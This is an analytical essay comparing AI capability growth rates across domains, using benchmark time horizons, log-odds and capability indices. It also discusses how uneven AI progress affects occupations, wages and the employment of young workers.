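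Several things could explain this. AI companies may be withholding their best optimisation results, or people may be spending far less on these problems than on mathematics. Years of work by specialists may also have left little to gain. The records might look different by now. In August, the older lists of mathematical problems showed only weak signs of acceleration, and the big wave of published solutions came after that.

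On the tasks measured so far, AI has improved at research mathematics and scientific computing at least as fast as at software. It has improved less at analyzing genetic data, though this was measured over only one release. Tests in the rest of biology and chemistry are too hard to interpret to allow an estimate of the growth rate.

### When the work needs a laboratory

Some scientific work has to wait for physical experiments. Learning what an enzyme does, for example, generally requires making and testing it, and running more AI agents does not make cells grow faster.

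Suppose a study needs six months of planning and analysis on a computer and 18 months of experiments. If AI makes the computer work ten times as fast, the study still takes 18.6 months, down from 24. If AI also chooses experiments so well that researchers need only half as many, the study takes 9.6 months. The larger saving depends on AI's scientific judgment, which a test of data analysis does little to measure.

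Replicating a published paper may take only computation, or it may require a new physical experiment. Rerunning a paper's code on its original data is a software task, so an AI agent should get better at it as its programming improves. If the paper reports an experiment on mice, checking the result means repeating the experiment, and the work with the animals takes as long as it did the first time.

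Progress in experiment planning is harder to measure. A model can write a protocol in minutes and an expert can check it for mistakes, but a protocol that looks correct may still fail in practice. To measure progress properly, researchers would have to ask successive models to plan the same experiments and then have a laboratory carry out every plan. If each round took six months, several newer models would probably be out before the first results came in. Much of science also lacks a simple score, even when the experiment works. *Q* points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work qualitatively, and that the fields with a single number to track tend to be those where results are easy to check.

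## One growth rate or several

The growth figures for the different kinds of work use different measures and cover different periods. Converting them to monthly gains in log-odds, where possible, makes them easier to compare:

| Kind of work | Measure and period | Latest level | Monthly gain in log-odds | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Time horizon, to November 2026 | 27 hours | 0.17 | 3.6 months |
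| Computer use | OSWorld completion rate, spring 2025 to August 2026 | 86% | 0.13 | 4.5 months with an assumed slope (2.3 to 9 with others) |
| Short written answers | Share usable without edits, spring 2024 to summer 2025 | 71% on 1.5-hour tasks | 0.034 | Not meaningful, because length hardly matters |
| Office files | GDPval win-or-tie rate, May 2024 to April 2026 | 84.9% | 0.16 | Nobody has fitted one |
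| Freelance projects | Automation rate, June 2025 to mid-2026 | 15.8% | 0.17 | None, because success does not fall with length |
| Research mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 completion rate, October 2025 to August 2026 | 97.6% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.5 months, but on Project Euler |
| Scientific computing | Terminal-Bench Science, one release to the next | 64.6% | 0.6 | Nobody has fitted one |
| Analysis of genetic data | GeneBench Pro, same two releases | 37.1% | 0.07 | Nobody has fitted one |
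| Driving (Tesla) | Miles between critical takeovers, 2022 to June 2026 | 1,950 miles | Not comparable | About 25 months until May 2025, then 5 to 6 |

Software, computer use, office files and freelance projects all improved by 0.13 to 0.17 a month, as the common-rate hypothesis predicts, even though people judge the results in two of these areas and programs judge them in the other two. However, the rates could also agree because the benchmarks have similar lifespans. Any benchmark whose scores climb from 10% to 90% in two to three years gains 0.12 to 0.18 a month. This objection is weakest for software, which has a much longer record.

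Mathematics and short written answers fall outside this range. The gain on FrontierMath exceeds the gain on freelance projects by about 0.25 a month, with a margin of error of 0.17, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Written answers improved about a quarter as fast as software work did at the time, though inconsistent raters could explain much of that difference.

### A test that could decide it

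The ideal test would extend the straight-line formula for one domain to all of them. For model m, released in month t, the horizon h in domain d would be:

log₂ h(d, m) = a(d) + g(d) × t(m) + s(m) + noise

Each domain has its own starting level a and growth rate g. The term s(m) is positive for a model that is above the trend in every domain and negative for one that is below it in every domain. Researchers would fit this formula twice, once with a separate g for each domain and once with a single g for all. If separate rates reduce the errors by more than noise would explain, the common-rate hypothesis fails.

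Comparing domains two at a time would be misleading, because ten domains make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would seem to differ by chance alone. An estimate of how far apart the growth rates are is more useful than a yes or no on whether they differ, since no two are likely to be exactly equal. Over ten years, a domain that grows 5% more slowly than another falls six months further behind, while one that grows half as fast falls five years further behind.

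The test needs a lot of data. Suppose researchers measure eight frontier models, released at even intervals over two years, in two domains, and the horizons typically differ from their trend by a factor of two. The difference between the growth rates then has a margin of error of about ±0.125 doublings a month. That equals the difference between doubling every four months and every eight, so the test would fail to detect a twofold difference in speed about half the time. To have the same chance of telling four months from five, researchers would need about 64 models over the same two years, or eight models spread over five years. Errors of a factor of two are plausible. Even in software, the best-measured domain, METR (2026) put the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the estimate.

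Testing the same models in both domains makes it easier to compare growth rates. A release that is unusually strong everywhere lengthens both horizons, so its strength cancels out of the ratio between them. Comparing growth rates then means checking whether that ratio drifts from one release to the next. If such shared strengths account for three quarters of the variance around the trends, using the same models halves the margin of error.

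No existing dataset meets all the requirements:

| What the test needs | What the present data lack |
|---|---|
| The same models in every domain | The study of written answers ends with models from August 2025, and the corrected FrontierMath series starts that October |
| Many release dates | OpenAI's side-by-side results compare two models about three months apart |
| The same agent software and budget | The freelance test raised its spending limit from $30 to as much as $150 and added a reviewing agent |
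| Measured human times, from people with similar experience | METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and professionals estimated or reported their own times for office files and freelance projects |
| Results for each task | OSWorld gave METR only overall scores, so it had to assume the slope |
| Tasks from very easy to very hard | Models have reached the ceiling on FrontierMath, and freelance projects started close to the floor |

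The two studies that come closest to testing this reach different results. Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models within each job family, using the same rating scale, and found that the models had improved about equally in most families. But all the tasks called for short written answers. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 covers more varied work but spans only three months. Its gains ranged from 0.09 in log-odds on software projects to 1.21 on computer use.

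The result would also depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between domains. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of complex inference coding, both of which would normally count as software. Combining them could hide two different growth rates.

### The case for a common factor

A different kind of evidence suggests that AI has something like a single general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index summarises each model's results on many benchmarks as one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method, which rests on this formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

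log-odds of the score = α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and α is 2, the log-odds are 1 and the score is 73%.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so one benchmark has to set both. Epoch AI's current index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

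An index that gives each model a single number explains, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's software horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests that coding, mathematics and general knowledge are related abilities, because an index that mixed unrelated ones should not predict software horizons better than most single benchmarks do.

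Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the same kind of data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the twelve heaviest weights ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so the sum measures how well a model does on the benchmarks overall. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more uniform than they are.

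Most of the remaining variation looked like noise, but one smaller component was borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, including on OSWorld, but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the analyst recognised this profile as that of Anthropic's Claude models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve across the board because companies pay for progress on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world, growth rates would stay similar only as long as companies invested in every domain.

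Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The gap between software and mathematics may be shrinking, though. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the mathematics version of the index were within one point of their general scores. One point is roughly a fifth of a doubling by the conversion above, or about three weeks of progress at the current software pace.

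### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and the horizon doubles every 4 months in one domain and every 20 months in another:

| Month of release | Faster domain | Slower domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 10 min | 1 |
| 4 | 20 min | 11.5 min | 1.7 |
| 8 | 40 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 |
| 12 | 80 min | 15.2 min | 5.3 |
| 16 | 160 min | 17.4 min | 9.2 |
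| 20 | 320 min | 20 min | 16 |

The models rank in the same order in both domains, so the rank correlation is 1. The faster domain gains five doublings for each doubling in the slower one, so the logarithms of the two horizons lie on a straight line. Their correlation is also 1, and a single component explains all the variation. Yet the ratio between the two horizons has grown 16-fold in 20 months. A common factor is therefore evidence that domains improve together, but not evidence about whether they improve equally fast.

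This matters for real data, which includes models from many years. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. But Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. GPT-2 is worse than Opus 4.5 at everything, so including both raises every correlation.

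A more informative check would be to remove each domain's trend, then see whether models that are unusually good for their date in one domain are also unusually good in others. That would help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, but it still wouldn't compare growth rates, because removing the trends removes the rates too.

A more basic problem is that the index doesn't separate how fast AI improves at a skill from how similar a benchmark's tasks are in difficulty. In its formula, a one-unit rise in capability raises the log-odds on a benchmark by α. Researchers usually interpret a large α as a sign that the tasks are similar in difficulty, so that models go from failing most to passing most within a short time. But a large α could also mean that AI is improving unusually fast at the skill being tested.

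The data can't separate these explanations. Suppose ability in some domain rises k times as fast as general capability, and the log-odds rise by s for each unit of that ability. The fitted slope is then s × k. A domain that improves at twice the general rate (k = 2, s = 1) will produce the same scores for every model as one that improves at the general rate but has more uniform tasks (k = 1, s = 2), so adding more models would not help tell them apart.

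This is also why the single-domain versions of the index can't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the slopes and difficulties from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one domain, such as mathematics. The mathematics and software versions then rise at the same overall pace as the general index, whatever the true rates are. Epoch AI says they cannot be used to compare long-term progress between domains. The single-domain versions can reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that goes from below average to above average at mathematics.

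Separating growth in ability from the spread of task difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from AI scores. Human working time is the obvious candidate, so time horizons, where they can be fitted, are more useful than the index for this question.

### The choice of units

Even with good data, the ranking of growth rates depends on how researchers express them:

| Kind of work | Percentage points a year | Log-odds a year | Horizon doubling time |
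|---|---|---|---|
| Short written answers | 8 to 10 | 0.4 | 2.7 months |
| Freelance projects | 13 | 2.0 | None |
| Computer use | 33 | 1.6 | 4.5 months |
| Office files | 38 | 1.9 | Nobody has fitted one |
| Software | Depends on task length | 2.0 | 3.6 months |

Written answers have the slowest growth in percentage points and log-odds but the shortest doubling time, because success on them hardly depends on task length. Freelance projects are among the slowest to improve in percentage points but improve as fast as software in log-odds. Someone could therefore cite percentage points to argue that office work is improving three times as fast as freelance design, or log-odds to argue that the two are improving equally fast.

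Within software, the choice between log-odds and horizons matters less. Nguyen and Fithian compared two versions of METR's analysis, one that gives each AI model its own slope relating success to task length and one that uses the same slope for all models. The shared-slope version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, equal gains in log-odds give equal numbers of horizon doublings, at least where difficulty rises steadily with length.

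Across domains, slopes range from 0.08 per doubling of length for written answers to about 1.4 for programming contests. Domains with different slopes cannot have both the same growth rate in log-odds and the same horizon doubling time, so anyone who defends the common-rate hypothesis has to specify which unit it applies to. Log-odds are better for measuring how quickly AI is becoming reliable at a fixed set of tasks, while horizons are better for measuring how quickly it is becoming able to do longer tasks.

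One way around the problem is to compare the dates when each domain reaches a given level of performance. If one domain always trails the other by the same number of months, the two share a rate for forecasting purposes, even if progress isn't exponential. Stretching or squeezing the performance scale doesn't change those dates, provided the same change applies to both domains.

Computer use is the only domain with enough data for this comparison with software. Its lag of roughly two years has hardly changed since spring 2025, which is the best evidence that two domains with very different starting points can grow at the same rate. The comparison assumes that a minute of human work means the same in both. But a constant error in the human times, of the kind ErnestScribbler tested, would change the size of the measured lag and hardly affect its trend.

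### What changed in 2024

Growth rates in at least some domains rose after 2024. Epoch AI found a speed-up in its general index as well as in mathematics and software. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well each predicted the next six months of results. The best description of all three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, with a one-time jump between them. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

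*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar change with its own method. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems, because the method also detected one 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

Epoch AI's three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, so capability growth may have sped up only in those fields, which would support the different-rates hypothesis for the years since 2024. Growth may also have sped up in other domains without anyone having a long enough record to notice. The freelance index began in 2025, and the GDPval series has only one model from before reasoning models appeared, so neither can show how fast capability grew before the change.

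Even a temporary speed-up leaves a lasting gap. Suppose capability in two domains starts level and doubles every eight months, until a new training method cuts the doubling time in one of them to four months. Two years later, the faster domain has doubled six times and the slower one three times, so the gap is eightfold. If the slower domain then also starts doubling every four months, it stays eightfold, or 12 months, behind. Someone who measured only this later period would see one growth rate and a constant gap, and would miss that the gap came from two years of different rates. The two-year lag in computer use could have arisen the same way.

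### Causes of a slower rate

The most popular explanation for different speeds is that some answers are easier to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can score each attempt. Newsroom America reports that it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined, as in choosing a new research direction. If this explanation is right, domains without automatic checking should improve more slowly, and the gap should widen, for as long as reinforcement learning remains the main source of progress.

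Open-ended research tasks fit this prediction so far, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Office files and freelance projects don't fit it, because people judge both, yet both gained log-odds about as fast as software. This could be partly because agents do much of this work by writing programs, so training on code helps them even when nobody can check the final result automatically. In that case, growth could slow once the remaining failures are matters of taste or judgment, such as the crude prongs on the engagement ring.

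Automatic checking is not always enough to speed up progress, as the optimisation records suggested. A program scores every answer on the coding benchmark WeirdML, but progress there did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies have not focused their training on working with few attempts and no outside tools, as WeirdML requires. Progress seems to depend on what companies choose to train on as well as what they can check, which is again closer to the contingent world than the deep one. Differences in speed that come from such choices could disappear when a company changes its priorities.

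Slow feedback is also a reason to expect slower growth. If it takes three months to find out whether a marketing plan or a laboratory protocol worked, a company can test thousands of plans at once, but it gets only four rounds a year to build on earlier results. A coding task that takes a minute to check allows hundreds of rounds a day. Training on faster substitutes, such as expert ratings of the plan, would speed this up, but the model would learn to produce plans that look good to experts, whether or not they work. No benchmark of work with feedback this slow covers enough generations of models to show a trend.

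Driving may have a related problem, because critical mistakes are so rare that each one takes hundreds of miles to observe. Tesla's progress was slow until 2025. If its recent doubling time of five to six months holds for more than one new software version, that would suggest progress in such domains can speed up.

### Causes of an offset

An awkward interface should mainly shorten the time horizon rather than slow its growth. If working through a screen lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, the horizon shrinks by a constant factor and its doubling time stays the same. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a penalty of 3.4 would produce the 50-fold gap that METR found between computer use and software.

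This only works if AI gets better at handling the interface along with everything else. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and an agent makes a clicking error on 1% of them and some other error on 4%. Let the other errors halve every four months. The number of steps that the agent can complete half the time then depends heavily on whether its clicking improves too:

| Month | Clicking errors stay at 1% | Clicking errors also halve |
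|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 steps | 14 steps |
| 4 | 23 steps | 27 steps |
| 8 | 34 steps | 55 steps |
| 12 | 46 steps | 111 steps |
| 16 | 55 steps | 221 steps |

If the rate of clicking errors stays constant, the agent can never get beyond 69 steps, however well it reasons. Early results would look like slightly slower growth, and the stall would become clear only later. Computer use hasn't followed this path. Models became much better at locating items on a screen, and computer use stayed about two years behind software.

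Missing context also tends to create an offset, like the one between METR's contractors and the maintainers who knew its code. The offset would shrink if companies gave agents access to old emails, meeting notes and files, and it could shrink quickly even if the models didn't improve.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening, which a constant lack of context would not explain. METR says it doesn't know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. The choice of units can make a constant lack of context look like slower growth. If some requests depend on information the agent never gets, they shorten its horizon without affecting the doubling time, just as impossible requests do. But if such requests make up 30% of a fixed set of tasks, the agent's completion rate will level off at 70%, and its progress will seem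 to have stopped.

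## What uneven progress means for occupations

Most jobs combine several kinds of work, so how AI helps or harms a worker depends on how unevenly it progresses across them, as well as on its progress in each. Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, each taking a share of working time. A nurse, for example, measures blood pressure, reassures patients and keeps records. An AI model that becomes good at record-keeping affects only the part of the nurse's week spent on records.

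Accounting for how long tasks take can greatly change estimates of an occupation's exposure to AI. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working time taken up by each of nearly 18,000 tasks. US government surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes, so the researchers asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer, then looked for durations that add up to a normal working day. By a widely used measure, language models could greatly speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed to AI by the same measure, and shifted the list from clerical jobs towards analytical ones.

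An average success rate across a job's tasks doesn't show whether AI can do the whole job. Suppose a job has five equal tasks and AI succeeds at 80% of them on average. If it has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each task, it completes all five about a third of the time. If it always succeeds at four and always fails at the fifth, the average is still 80%, but it never completes the job. The second AI may still be more useful, because a person knows which task to take over and doesn't have to check the other four.

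Benchmark averages for an occupation often leave out most of its work activities. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three AI models average 0.89 on questions linked to the work of administrative managers, but the questions cover only two of the ten work activities. For mortgage loan processors, the score is 0.84, based on one activity out of ten.

The bundle model also has a weakness that better data wouldn't fix. Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, warns that it misses spillovers between tasks. For example, a doctor who no longer writes up consultations might remember the patients less well.

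### A job with two halves

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. A job consists of two tasks that each take a person 40 hours. AI's time horizon is 16 hours in the domain of the first task and 20 minutes in the domain of the second, a 48-fold gap. The time until the horizon h reaches the task length L is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(L / h)

The stronger domain needs 1.3 doublings, or about 5 months if its horizon doubles every four months. The weaker domain needs 6.9 doublings. That takes about 28 months at the same doubling time, but 83 months if the weaker domain doubles only once a year. In between, AI can do one half of the job and a person has to do the other:

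| Required success rate | Stronger half | Weaker half, doubling every 4 months | Weaker half, doubling every 12 months | Partial automation at equal rates | Partial automation at different rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 28 months | 83 months | 22 months | 78 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 37 months | 111 months | 22 months | 96 months |
| 99% | 36 months | 58 months | 175 months | 22 months | 139 months |

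The last two rows assume METR's average software slope of 0.6 per doubling in both domains, and the 99% row extends the curve well beyond existing measurements. If both domains progress at the same rate, a stricter standard delays both halves equally, so partial automation lasts 22 months at every standard. If the rates differ, partial automation lasts six and a half years at the lowest standard and more than eleven at the highest. Employers who need reliable work therefore have more reason than others to care which hypothesis is right.

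During this period, average capability is a poor guide to whether AI can complete both halves of the work. After 16 months of improvement at equal rates, AI would succeed 83% of the time on the stronger half and 15% on the weaker one. The average is 49%, but the chance of completing both is 12%.

Task length affects the order in which tasks become automatable. Suppose the example also includes a 400-hour task in the stronger domain and a four-hour task in the weaker one. At equal rates, AI reaches the four-hour task after 14 months and the 400-hour task after 19. If the length of task AI can complete in the weaker domain instead doubles once a year, AI takes 43 months to reach the four-hour task, so the 400-hour task comes first. Faster or slower progress under the common-rate hypothesis shortens or lengthens the whole schedule, but the order can change only if the rates differ.

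People can shorten the wait if they can split the task AI is weaker at into pieces and combine the results. AI could do a one-hour piece after 6 months if its capability grows at the same rate on both tasks, or after 19 months if the rates differ.

These dates only make sense for work where longer tasks are harder for AI. They don't apply to a bundle of short written answers or freelance projects.

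### When the remaining work gains value

If AI did the half of the job it is better at, at no cost and with nobody needing to check it, each worker could produce twice as much. Whether the employer then needs fewer workers depends on demand. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can then make ten and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many, the firm hires more workers. In the job where AI does half the work, sales would have to double to keep everyone employed.

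Automation can also improve the part that people still do. Imas describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the value of the output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad step can spoil everything. A worker divides the day evenly between n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over k of them, the worker has more time for the rest. Let x be the quality of AI's work relative to the worker's earlier work on the same tasks. Output then changes by this factor:

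xᵏ × (n / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With two tasks, one of them automated, the factor is 2x, so output rises as long as AI's work is more than half as good as the worker's was. With ten tasks and one automated, AI's work needs to be only about 39% as good. These thresholds leave out the cost of the AI, and they are probably too low, because doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality. But the model explains how a worker can become more valuable when AI takes over part of the job, even if it does that part a little worse.

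This gain lasts only while AI cannot do the other tasks. Imas points out that an employer has the strongest reason to automate the last human task in a job, because doing so saves the whole wage. In the two-half job, the worker would be protected for about two years if AI improved at the same rate on both halves, and for at least six if the rates differed. Employers could also keep the worker after AI becomes able to do the whole job, because *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds cases in which partial automation is the better choice even though full automation is feasible.

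The saving from automation also depends on the order of the tasks, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If AI can do three steps in a row, a person may need to check only the final result. If human steps separate them, the work has to pass between AI and a person each time, and automating the same share of tasks saves less.

Historical evidence suggests that uneven automation is easier on workers than even automation. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) matched patents going back to the nineteenth century with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. Employment grew less in occupations where new technology applied to more of the work on average. Among occupations with the same average, it grew more where the technology was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their time to the rest. An economist whose expense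 reports are filed by a program can spend that time on research, but telephone operators had little other work to shift to when automatic switching took over nearly everything they did.

On this evidence, the gap between AI's strong and weak domains protects workers who do both kinds of work. As AI improves in its weaker domain, technology applies to more of their job and applies more evenly. Both changes reduce demand for these workers. However, the data don't show which firms adopted each technology, and the effects of earlier machines may not predict those of AI well.

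### When the same unevenness hurts workers

Workers can be worse off after partial automation if AI takes over the tasks their pay depended on. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on wages and employment depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the ones removed. If a machine removes the simple tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so wages rise and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so wages fall and employment rises. Past automation in the United States had both effects, according to the paper.

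Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* reports that employment in these occupations fell by a third while real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. For inventory clerks, Autor and Thompson predict the opposite, lower wages and more jobs.

AI can learn difficult tasks before simple ones. It became good at programming and mathematics, which take people years to learn, while it was still bad at clicking the right button. In the workflow study described earlier, the agent Manus completed a data analysis once a person had found the files for it. If work were normally divided this way, the person would be left with the part that needs the least training. Slow AI progress on that part would then keep people employed for longer, but at lower pay.

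People with the same job title can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, used American workers' wages and job changes to estimate how skilled they are at different tasks, then simulated automation by language models. In the simulation, office workers who were best at processing information lost their advantage, moved to other occupations and earned less. Colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who had avoided office jobs because they were bad at the tasks AI took over.

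Junior workers may be the most vulnerable because they tend to do a narrower range of tasks. Suppose that in the two-half job, a trainee does only the half where AI is stronger and a senior colleague does the other half. After five months, AI can do half of the occupation's work but all of the trainee's. AI's lag in the other half protects only the senior colleague, and the occupation may later run short of people who have learned to do that half.

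### What AI can do and who uses it

Researchers measure AI capability separately from AI use. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) measure capability in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They split the tasks of nearly 900 US occupations into 99,157 smaller pieces and used three language models to rate each piece for four stages of AI, from before chatbots to today's agents. The ratings covered how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the piece alone, and whether people kept an advantage. The average exposure score rose from 12 to 45 out of 100, with a rise of 65 points for computer programmers and 9 for dishwashers.

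The spread between occupations also grew, from a standard deviation of 7 points to 17. This is not strong evidence for the different-rates hypothesis, because the score is as misleading about growth as percentage points are, and it reflects language models' opinions about AI rather than test results.

Use is much less widespread than capability. In May 2026, 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* The full study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, shows how unevenly this use is spread. The researchers asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they do, and which of those AI regularly helps with. The last column gives the rate they would expect from how exposed the occupation is:

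| Occupation | Use AI at work | Expected from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Some of these groups may be small, since the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. Chance could explain much of the surprisingly high figure for construction equipment operators, but use is low across several clerical occupations. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers more often handle confidential data or follow fixed procedures, while executives can choose how they work.

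Even within an occupation, people differ widely in whether they use AI for a task. No task has a usage rate above 70%. The task explains only 11% of the variation in whether people use AI, and accounting for the person as well raises this to 44%. A model that can do a task may therefore change how one worker does it without affecting a colleague.

Regular help from AI is also much less than automation. A chief executive who drafts memos with a chatbot counts as a user, though AI may do very little of the job. The survey can miss automation altogether. If a system answers customers directly, customer service staff don't use it, and any clerks it replaced are no longer in the occupation to answer the survey.

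### Employment up to mid-2026

AI has not noticeably reduced total employment, but fewer young people are getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

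The declines occurred in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the view that partial automation can help workers, but it does not prove that AI caused the difference. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9.

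Dominski and colleagues find a similar pattern in the government's monthly household survey. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for every 12 points its exposure had risen. This estimate depends heavily on data from early 2026, since periods ending in 2025 give only 3% to 5%. Also controlling for remote work can reduce the estimate by up to half. The same comparison for the years before generative AI shows almost no decline.

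Differences in AI capability growth are a poor guide to which occupations lose young workers, since the biggest losses were not in the occupations where AI had advanced most. Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 2%, although their exposure rose by 53 points on average.

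The bundle model could explain this, since an entry-level customer service job may consist largely of answering routine questions, while a developer also decides what to build and finds out why it fails. Demand may also differ, if companies want much more software when it gets cheaper but customers don't ask more questions. Neither dataset records the tasks that each person does, so these explanations are guesses.

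The wage predictions have less support so far. Removing simple tasks should raise pay for the workers who remain. Average hourly pay in exposed occupations did rise, by about 2% for every 12 points of exposure, but only because the workforce became older and more educated. Dominski and colleagues find no change in pay for workers with the same characteristics, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay changed little. Wages may take longer to respond than hiring.

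Schmidt and colleagues predict that AI will shift demand towards occupations with lower pay and less education. Young people's employment held up in healthcare and food service, as the prediction implies. In the household survey, the losses fell mainly on young people without a degree, while graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs. These changes happened within exposed occupations, so they don't contradict a prediction about shifts between occupations.

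### Management, nursing and manual work

Growth rates come from the work that researchers choose to test, and they test little of what many people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match examples from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs dominate the benchmarks but make up only 7.6% of employment:

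| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is the most striking gap in the evidence, because executives are among the heaviest users of AI. They evidently find it useful, but their use doesn't show how fast it is improving at management. It is easy to test how well AI reads a report or drafts a plan, but harder to test how well it chooses whom to promote, because the result may take years to become clear and nobody learns how the other candidate would have done. AI could turn out to progress on some management tasks as it does on office files, while its progress on others can't be measured.

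In nursing, the tested part is much smaller because GDPval covers only the work done on a computer. Only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses use generative AI at work. Among surveyed workers who take specimens from patients, measure their vital signs or prepare treatment areas, none use it for those tasks.

Suppose records take up a quarter of a nurse's week. An AI that kept them perfectly would free 10 hours out of 40, enough to care for a third more patients. Further progress in record-keeping would free no more hours, however short its doubling time. The pace of any further automation would depend on AI's progress in physical care, for which no one has measured a time horizon or growth rate.

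AI use also lags behind capability in medical tasks. Only 14.6% of people who prepare health documents use AI to do so, about half the rate that Bick and colleagues would expect from the task's exposure to AI. They point to privacy rules and liability. Faster capability growth would not remove either obstacle.

For manual work, a low exposure score mostly reflects which technology the researchers asked about. Dominski and colleagues rated exposure to chatbots, reasoning models and software agents, so the nine-point rise in the score for dishwashers is little evidence of how fast robots are improving. Robots could improve at a quite different speed.

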